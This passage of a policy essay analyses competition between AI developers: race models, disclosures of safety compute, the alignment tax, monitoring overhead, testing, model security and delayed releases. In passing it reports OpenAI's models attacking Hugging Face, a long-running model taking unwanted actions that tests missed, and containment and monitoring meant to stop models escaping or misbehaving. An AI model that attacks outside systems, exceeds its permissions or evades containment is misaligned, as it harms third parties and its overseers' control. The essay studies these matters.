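With the most severe restraint, the rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points. That is 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of the fall doesn't depend on the rivals slowing. Gan's formulas imply that if they had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%, because one of three dangerous projects had become much safer. This benefit would disappear if only the leader could cause a catastrophe, as in the earlier worked example.

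By the same formulas, severe restraint cuts a developer's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in eighty. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive, while each rival's more than doubles. A more moderate cut, to 10%, reduces the developer's payoff by only about 2% and still lowers the risk by seven percentage points. The developers in Gan's model are identical, but if the restrained one were much safer than its rivals, the benefit of holding back would be smaller.

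Rivals do not always slow down in this model. When one developer falls back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But if their odds are still below one half, they also move closer to an even contest, where a head start changes the odds more, which gives them a reason to speed up. Near the starting point, they slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of the business that each developer keeps anyway, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is enough, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three developers and more than fifteen times with five. In an industry with five leading developers, speeds could therefore easily be substitutes, meaning that rivals speed up when one developer slows down.

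Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize three times the value of the business, which puts it exactly on the borderline. A small act of restraint there has no effect on rivals, but a large one slows them. Each developer sets one research share for the whole period, so unlike developers in Fudenberg and Koh's models, they cannot reward restraint or retaliate later.

### Safety measures that leave speed alone

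A government might require every developer to devote more compute to safety without limiting its speed. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Racing developers offset some of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, which raises that share from 50% to 75%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

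If safety research becomes more productive instead, developers again race faster, which cancels roughly 26% to 34% of the gain. Gan concludes that audits without a speed limit, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, do not slow the race because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. The audits may still make the race less dangerous. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, and the developers in it can't respond to what an auditor finds. If they could, an audit that revealed secret progress might slow them, which is why Fudenberg and Koh favour disclosing internal capabilities.

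Changing the price of compute could also affect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. If performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only when *θ* is above 1. At a *θ* of 1.5, quadrupling both kinds of spending lowers a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%. At 0.5, it raises them by about 41%. A tax on compute could therefore increase or reduce safety, depending on *θ*, which nobody has measured well.

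Subsidies also have mixed effects. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford plenty of safety. A smaller one can intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer usually helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more safety-conscious. These results were calculated for particular parameter values and may not hold for others. Even so, being slightly more careful than its rivals is not enough to justify subsidising a developer.

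### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired participants in a simple race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in every round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

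The winner then risked losing everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

These rules make it very tempting to play Unsafe while the other player plays Safe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has an expected payoff of about 99, even at the highest risk level.

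Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Unsafe less when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' scores on a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The findings about rivals come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so they still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

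In that analysis, participants copied each other, so speeds behaved like complements in this game. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just done so. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often overall. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. Being behind probably pushes cautious players towards risk, but the evidence for the copying is much stronger.

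Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language model endpoints play the same game in races with two to five players. They first tested the models' understanding with 41 questions about the game's rules, payoffs and current state. Models could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or renaming the possible answers sometimes changed their next move, although the game was the same.

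The models had no common strategy. Two models that played Unsafe about equally often overall could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues warn against treating a model's choice of "Safe" as evidence that it is safe in general. Their results apply to the models and prompts they tested and are weak evidence of how companies behave.

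### From a laboratory game to a company

The human experiment shows that people may respond strongly to a rival's conduct even when the stated risk barely affects them. This counts against the assumption that rivals always carry on when one developer holds back. The experiment cannot show how much a company would slow down, because the game differs from the industry in ways that matter for this question.

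Only the winner of the game faced the danger, so no participant had to fear a rival's carelessness, and the experiment can't test whether a shared hazard encourages restraint. Participants also learned after every round exactly what their opponent had done, but developers can't copy restraint they don't see. Their response could therefore be weaker than the participants'. It could also be stronger, since companies deal with one another for years and a catastrophe would hurt them far more than losing a prize.

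Companies also decide differently from participants, who can switch from Unsafe to Safe instantly. A developer has half-finished training runs, and some of its investors, customers and staff will resist a change of pace. The best evidence on how developers respond would come from a case where one visibly held back while its rivals were free to react. OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 is the nearest example so far.

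## What developers disclose about safety spending

Outsiders know very little about how much developers spend on safety, so it is hard to tell whether a developer cuts that spending when its rivals speed up. The most useful evidence is a set of figures covering one week at Anthropic and a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measurements cover how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how Anthropic divides its compute. The company also explained its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic called compute "among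 the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work covers 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% in the same week. The two shares may overlap because an AI agent can do safety research, so adding them could count some work twice.

Both are shares of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. A developer could truthfully report different shares depending on which total it uses and what it counts as safety. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, research with little effect on capability takes 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute. Counting the classifiers that screen for misuse as well raises the share of all compute to 8%.

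Anthropic's accounts allow a rough dollar estimate of the compute it uses for safety work. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. If research took at least half and the July share held throughout, safety work used at least $267 million of compute in those six months. At that rate, a year of safety compute would cost more than the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

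A single week may not be typical, because a large training run that week would lower the safety share. The figure also leaves out staff, time and lost sales.

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, and that it would now redouble its safety and alignment work. Those efforts include informing the public and arguing for regulation, neither of which needs many chips, so the 6% neither confirms nor contradicts him. A second measurement, taken the same way, could test the promise to redouble that work. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Anthropic plans to issue the report every year, and it would be a natural place to publish a second measurement.

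### When rivals are the reason for secrecy

Competition also limits what developers are willing to publish. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Anthropic, the purpose was to keep back confidential details that could help its rivals move faster.

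METR had at least secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that material is missing, though they can't judge it for themselves.

Anthropic's reason is fair for research methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for safety spending, because developers in the basic racing model have no reason to hide it. But a rival that knew Anthropic's total compute and how all of it was divided could work out how much went into building the next model. A developer could avoid this by publishing only the share that goes to safety.

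### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI had disbanded the team by the following May. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from a general budget that the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down this team's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said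 the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Leike publicly supported their account when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute coming in the last year.

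The promise was also for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's supply kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units a year at that point and its supply tripled annually, about the rate at which Josh You finds its compute spending has grown. Over four years it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, for a total of 4,000. OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 20 units a year, which is 2% of that total, or 20 units spread over the four years, which is 0.5%.

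A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to a second-hand summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That share would fall short of both the 20% and the 5% readings for the team's first and only year. It would fit only the reading in which most of the compute came at the end, and OpenAI disbanded the team more than three years before then. The repeated refusals of the team's requests for chips are harder to excuse than the low share, because the team was still far below any total it might eventually have received.

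After disbanding the team, OpenAI moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their plan as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing the models then in development. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety committee the authority to delay a release.

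By 2026 OpenAI was making alignment changes at every stage of training, as it did with Astra. This may well work better than leaving alignment to a separate team, but it is much harder to measure because changes spread across a training run don't have their own budget or staff list.

### Counting people

Most of what the public knows about safety staffing concerns people leaving, so staff numbers may be no easier to interpret than compute, even for alignment work. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI in the months before May 2024. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight departures, including that of John Schulman, another co-founder.

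Losing so many senior people in a few months was a bad sign, and some explained why they left. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had "gradually lost trust" in the ability of OpenAI's leadership to handle very capable AI responsibly. Even so, a list of departures doesn't show how many people stayed or whom the company hired. OpenAI reassigned the superalignment staff, some of whom may have continued similar work under another manager.

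Safety headcounts also depend on how developers classify their staff. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might belong to a safety team at one developer and a product team at another. If the second developer moved that engineer to a new safety team, its safety headcount would grow even though the engineer's work stayed the same.

### Grades from outside

Independent indexes cover more companies. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's campaign group. Its December 2025 edition graded eight developers on 35 indicators, such as whether they had published a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

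These grades allow a rough comparison between developers that publish very different information. But they are a poor measure of spending, because a company that spends heavily and reveals little will score badly. An index can also change its indicators between editions, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean that a company has cut anything.

### One project, several labels

Comparing compute directly would require developers to agree on what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen sort workloads by whether they improve capability, but admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

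Like the alignment training that customers also value, much ordinary safety work is borderline because it can also make models more capable or useful. A filter that removes instructions for making weapons from training data can also remove badly written text that would make the model worse. Researchers who test whether a model can break into computer systems learn about a danger, and they also learn which skills to train next. The superalignment team's experiments are a less obvious case. If a weak model can supervise a strong one, people may be able to control systems that they cannot fully check and may also get much more useful work out of them.

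The table uses illustrative figures to show how much the safety spending total depends on the definition. The narrow definition counts only projects that do little for capability, and the broad one counts every project with a safety purpose.

| Activity | Share of research compute (illustrative) | Counted under the narrow definition | Counted under the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models and improving algorithms | 74% | 0% | 0% |
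| Training the model to follow instructions and stay within its permissions | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Filtering training data | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Testing the model's hacking ability | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Testing whether the model would sabotage its developer | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Studying how to oversee models more capable than people | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Safety share** | | **4%** | **26%** |

The developer can report a safety share of 4% or 26% for the same work, depending on which definition it uses. Either definition can mislead. The narrow one makes a developer look careless if its best safety work also improves the product. The broad one lets a developer relabel projects it would have done anyway for commercial reasons. Dean and Larsen point out that developers may misclassify work in their own favour without intending to deceive.

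The meaning of Anthropic's 6% depends heavily on how broadly the company defined safety work. If the definition was narrow, Anthropic might do much more work that also helps safety. If it was broad, the 6% would cover nearly everything the company did for safety with its research chips that week.

Some disclosures are too imprecise even for this comparison. OpenAI calls the compute cost of its new misbehaviour monitor "significant", which could mean 1% of the company's compute or 10%. For meaningful comparisons, the other leading developers would have to publish the share of resources they spend on safety, using common definitions, and outside auditors would have to check how each developer classified its projects.

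### Compute without authority

The amount of compute a safety team receives does not measure its power to delay a launch. A team could run thousands of experiments and have no say over releases, while a few people with a veto could stop a dangerous model using hardly any chips. Astra, for example, had to pass an alignment check before OpenAI's staff could use it, and that kind of authority may require little compute.

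OpenAI's superalignment team did not have the compute it was promised. The promise gave the team no authority over the quarterly budget, so it depended on persuading executives. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to do that. He stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023, when he and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman as chief executive.

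According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. These rules determine who ultimately controls the company, but they don't show whether a worried evaluator could delay an imminent release, which may matter more for safety than another 1% of compute.

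### Could the figures reveal a cut?

A developer's figures could show that competition had reduced safety spending only if they covered the periods before and after a rival sped up and used the same definition for both. Anthropic's July figure has no earlier counterpart.

Even comparable figures for the share of compute spent on safety could mislead, because total compute is growing so fast. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. If, hypothetically, the company gave safety 20% of its compute in 2023 and 3% now, the annual amount would have risen from about $87 million to $1.2 billion even though the share fell.

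Whether a falling share counts as a cut depends on the work. A fixed set of experiments on how models reason needs the same number of chips, however many the rest of the company has. Monitoring has to grow with the number of agents in use, so a falling share could leave more of their actions unchecked. The speed of development also matters. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a developer that spends the same number of weeks testing each year has half as much testing time for each advance in capability.

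The share can also rise without any extra safety work. If a developer used 6% of its research compute for safety and then halved the rest, the share would rise to about 11%. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, so a higher share after such an agreement might reflect less capability research, more safety research or both.

The accounts from OpenAI come closer to showing a cut. Five of Kahn's sources said the superalignment team's trouble getting compute worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, though another said the team had struggled from the start. The timing points to internal politics at least as much as to competition. Leike blamed a preference for products, which rivals may have strengthened, but nobody in Kahn's report links a refused request for compute to a competitor's actions.

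## Which safety practices slow a developer down

An exact figure for a developer's safety spending would not show how much that spending slows the developer down. Devoting six per cent of research compute to safety might delay the next model by weeks, or it might save more time than it takes by catching mistakes early. The argument from rivals depends on a real delay, and the evidence for one varies widely between practices.

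### The safety tax

Researchers call this kind of cost a safety tax or alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, defines it as the extra cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The same idea applies to testing, monitoring and model security. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses to the tax. Developers can find ways to pay it, for example by agreeing that all of them will, or researchers can look for methods that reduce it. If reduction works, the argument from rivals is much weaker, because a developer can adopt a practice that costs nothing without its rivals' cooperation.

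The tax takes the same four forms as a developer's safety spending: compute, calendar time, staff and lost sales. A developer loses sales when a safeguard makes its product worse, blocks a legitimate request or keeps a model off the market while a rival's is available. It can partly trade one form for another, since buying more chips shortens many tests and hiring more staff can clear a backlog of security approvals.

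Jan Leike divided the alignment tax in a similar way while he was at OpenAI. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he separates lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. He also suggests a way of expressing lost performance as compute. If an aligned model needs 20% more compute in use to match an unaligned one, it pays a 20% tax. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. One that has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks pays 30%, because its average rises from one answer to 1.3. (Leike gives 40%, but those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.)

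Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what they are percentages of. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research that costs 1% as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% on that research would bring its total cost to only 11% of the cost of developing the model.

These are all gross delays, and the net delay is smaller if the practice also saves time. Suppose testing holds up every launch by two weeks, but without it one launch in four would end in a withdrawal that set the developer back six weeks. The testing saves a week and a half per launch on average, so the net delay is half a week. If one launch in three would have ended in a withdrawal, the testing would save as much time as it takes.

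Some technical definitions of the tax leave out the benefits of safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after that training, or as zero if performance stays level or rises. This measure can't record a gain, even if the training improves the model. Leike's account allows a negative tax, and he notes that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores.

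### Alignment training

The alignment tax was a concern in the early 2020s. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by having people compare GPT-3's answers and then rewarding the kind they preferred. According to Leike, the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training data back in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues that found losses in the same two skills and in reading comprehension. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models.

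Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers still preferred InstructGPT, which was aligned, to unaligned models of similar size. Human raters preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The original contained more knowledge, but it was hard to use because it hadn't been trained to help users. A developer that looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that alignment had made its product worse.

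The worry returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested open reasoning models and found that training for reasoning had made them less safe. Further safety training restored the safety but lowered their scores on three reasoning benchmarks. Training them simply to refuse dangerous requests restored more safety than training them on SafeChain, another set of safety examples, but lowered accuracy more. The trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training came after reasoning training.

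Later experiments suggest that the method caused much of the loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers trained a reasoning model with seven billion parameters on three sets of safety examples. The original examples brought average safety scores to between 98.4% and 99.5% but weakened the model's reasoning. When the researchers rewrote the examples to resemble the model's own writing, the model was about as safe or safer and kept its reasoning ability. Adding more of the original examples changed the model's earlier behaviour further and made its reasoning worse.

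*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. Training a model to imitate complete answers it did not write changes how it produces every part of a response, although only a few words may determine whether the response is safe. The paper proposes having the model write its own answers and concentrating the corrections on those few words. This improved the balance between safety and reasoning and made the model more resistant to unfamiliar attempts to trick it.

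Alignment can also start during pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the pre-training data improved a model's behaviour with only "a marginal effect on general capabilities". It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to add to their existing training, so complexity is part of the tax.

The 2025 survey found that the remedies left a slight loss in some of the earlier work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off. Most of the experiments on reasoning used open models far weaker than frontier models, and leading developers rarely publish scores for the same model with and without its alignment training.

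What developers do publish suggests that a lot of alignment work improves the product. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI listed fewer invented facts, closer attention to instructions and less flattery among the advances that made the model more useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions over such long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, which is also what customers want when they leave an agent running overnight.

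Refusals and filters are more likely to lose sales. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which launched with fewer restrictions, became more popular. Leike warned that the products also differed in other ways. But he thought that being even 10% more expensive than competitors could lose a developer many customers over time, because businesses that build on these models can easily switch suppliers.

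The staff and time needed for alignment slow developers less than they did. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort. By that reasoning, alignment's share of development costs shrinks as models grow, unless developers choose to do more. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI later cut the process to three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to last indefinitely, since people struggle to judge the hardest work and stronger models will need different methods.

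### Monitoring

The best single measurement of a safety tax is for monitoring. In August 2026, after its models' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded monitoring of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights.

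Like the system Anthropic planned in 2024, OpenAI's monitoring system saves compute by passing only suspicious activity to the parts that use more of it. Detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), and automated investigators then examine the whole course of the model's work. For models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

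A 20% overhead on monitored work slows a developer down by much less than 20%. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and monitors half of its work. That half now needs 60 units instead of 50, so the same research would take 110. The developer can therefore do only 100/110 of what it did before, and its effective compute falls by about 9%.

Research speed probably falls by less than compute does, because some ideas depend on people and others on experiments that extra chips cannot speed up. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a 9% loss of compute slows progress by about 5%. Parrack's estimate for American and Chinese developers implies almost the same relationship.

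| Share of research compute that the monitor covers | Loss of effective compute | Loss of research speed | Extra time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.3 weeks |
| 50% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.5 weeks |
| 100% | 16.7% | 8.7% | 5 weeks |

If speed were proportional to compute instead, the loss of speed would equal the loss of compute. But the table counts all the covered work as inference. If half the compute in a training run goes to updating weights, a 20% overhead on the rest adds only 10% to the run. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads but has not published the range.

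These losses are small compared with the growth in compute. A developer whose compute triples every year adds 10% in about a month, so giving up about that much to monitor half of its research sets it back about a month. That might matter in a close race, but a developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead.

Monitoring also takes up people's time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm can therefore interrupt an experiment. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of an earlier monitor conservative, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that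 OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring overhead, so it comes out of the company's own margin.

In return, monitoring may let the developer use models it would otherwise have to shut off. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after improving the model's alignment and adding a monitor that could follow a whole session and stop it. Without monitoring, OpenAI realistically could not have used the model at all. A developer that monitored half of its research would lose no time overall if the monitoring prevented one complete stoppage of two and a half weeks each year.

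### Evaluation

Reports from 2025 link shorter testing at OpenAI to pressure from its rivals. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that the company had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (The Decoder) reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the reasoning model o3 had days. People involved described less thorough work and too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

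Automation can let a developer do as much testing in less time. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, said that it had helped the company strike "a good balance", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI planned automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by deeper reviews. A computer can repeat thousands of known tests faster than people can, but discovering an ability that nobody thought to test for takes longer. The testers who complained evidently didn't think that automation had replaced that work.

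That same month, April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI had just promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" (OpenAI), so it could skip the report without breaking that promise as long as it decided which models counted as frontier.

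It was not obvious that GPT-4.1 was safe enough to need no safety report. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found the model three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI had said that the new model needed more explicit instructions, but SplxAI found that following this advice did not solve the problem. This was one company's test, and it concerned everyday misuse more than the catastrophic dangers that OpenAI's framework covers.

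It is hard to see what OpenAI gained by leaving out the card. If the company had run its usual tests, a few people could have written up the results in a little time. If it hadn't, it saved the cost of the tests, but that saving came from skipping them rather than from leaving out the card. Publishing results is one of the least demanding safety practices, and pressure from rivals is a poor excuse for dropping it.

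More than a year later, in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that outside testers were complaining again. Some said they were getting days with new models instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage, so they couldn't run large evaluations before the launch. The tests also required more and more compute. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he said.

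Some obstacles to outside testing would cost a developer very little to fix. Raising a tester's usage cap takes very little compute compared with serving millions of customers. EquiStamp, a company run by Chris Canal, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test. The test needed unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost at most $2 million, about 0.02% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. That is a lot of money for a small testing company, which would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

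The length of a test is a poor guide to how long it delays a launch. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and needs six weeks to prepare it for sale. If testing starts right away, a four-week test adds no delay and an eight-week test adds two weeks. If the testers get access only when everything else is ready, the eight-week test delays the launch by the full eight weeks. Giving them an early version can therefore save more time than shortening their work. The developer would still need a brief final check, since further training can change a model. Repairing any serious fault would also take time, but that delay would be due to the fault rather than the testing.

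This arrangement works less well for dangers that arise before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

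A check of that kind can delay research directly. If a 60-day training run stops for five checks of two days each, it takes 70 days, or 17% longer. The developer could instead save a copy of the model for the testers and keep training. It would then lose time only when a check failed and it had to discard two days of training. If one check in ten failed, the five checks would delay the run by one day on average.

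That is a large saving, but for two days at a time the developer would be training a model that might already be dangerous. A developer worried that a model will misbehave during training has to wait for the test results before continuing. Tests for this danger therefore slow the developer down more than tests for misuse by customers, which can usually run alongside other work before a launch.

### Model security

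OpenAI said in August that raising the security of its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, no developer has publicly measured the delays from model security as precisely as OpenAI measured the cost of monitoring.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then examined the other workloads one at a time. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was first in the queue, which shows that tight security can delay safety research too.

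OpenAI made these changes mainly for containment, which means stopping its own models from getting out. Many of the same controls help keep thieves out. For instance, reducing employees' standing privileges leaves an intruder with less to exploit. Much of the expense was for rebuilding systems the company had designed for weaker models, so it should be lower in later years, though approvals will remain slower.

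A developer worried about its position has to weigh the slowdown from stricter security controls against the lead it could lose to theft. Anyone who steals the leading model's weights catches up at once, provided they have the chips to run it. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and stricter controls slow its research by 2%, which is about a week over a year. On average, the controls protect its lead if they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by more than 4 percentage points, because 4% of six months is also about a week.

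If the lead were only three months, the controls would have to cut the chance by 8 percentage points. If the lead were six months and the controls slowed research by 5%, they would have to cut the chance by 10 points. A developer with no lead has the least to protect, and one that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them after release.

A company that believes its competitors will do anything to win should expect some of them to try to steal its work, so fear of rivals is a reason for model security. It could still be a reason against a security control that slowed the company so much that it lost more ground than it would from a likely theft.

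The company's own calculation also leaves out harm to other people. A thief can run the model without the filters and monitors on the developer's servers, so theft is dangerous even if the thief is not a competitor. This gives governments a reason to demand more protection than a developer would choose for itself. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A common requirement would slow competitors too, and regulators would need precise standards to enforce it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, objects that nobody could judge OpenAI's actual level of security from the general principles it had published.

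### Delayed releases and training pauses

The clearest examples of safety practices that slow a developer down are holding back a finished model and stopping the training of a new one.

A developer loses sales while it delays a release, but it can usually go on using the model for its own research, so it may not fall behind in capability. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that its safety committee can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

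The cost of delaying a launch depends on whether customers wait. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10%, but it launches a month late. If existing customers stay, the developer loses one twelfth of that 10%, or about 0.8% of a year's revenue. If the delay also drove away 2% of customers for good, losing them would cost more than twice as much in the first year. Customers are more likely to leave if a rival already sells an equally good model, so the argument about competition from rivals has some basis here. A staged release reduces the loss because at least some customers can start paying before the full launch.

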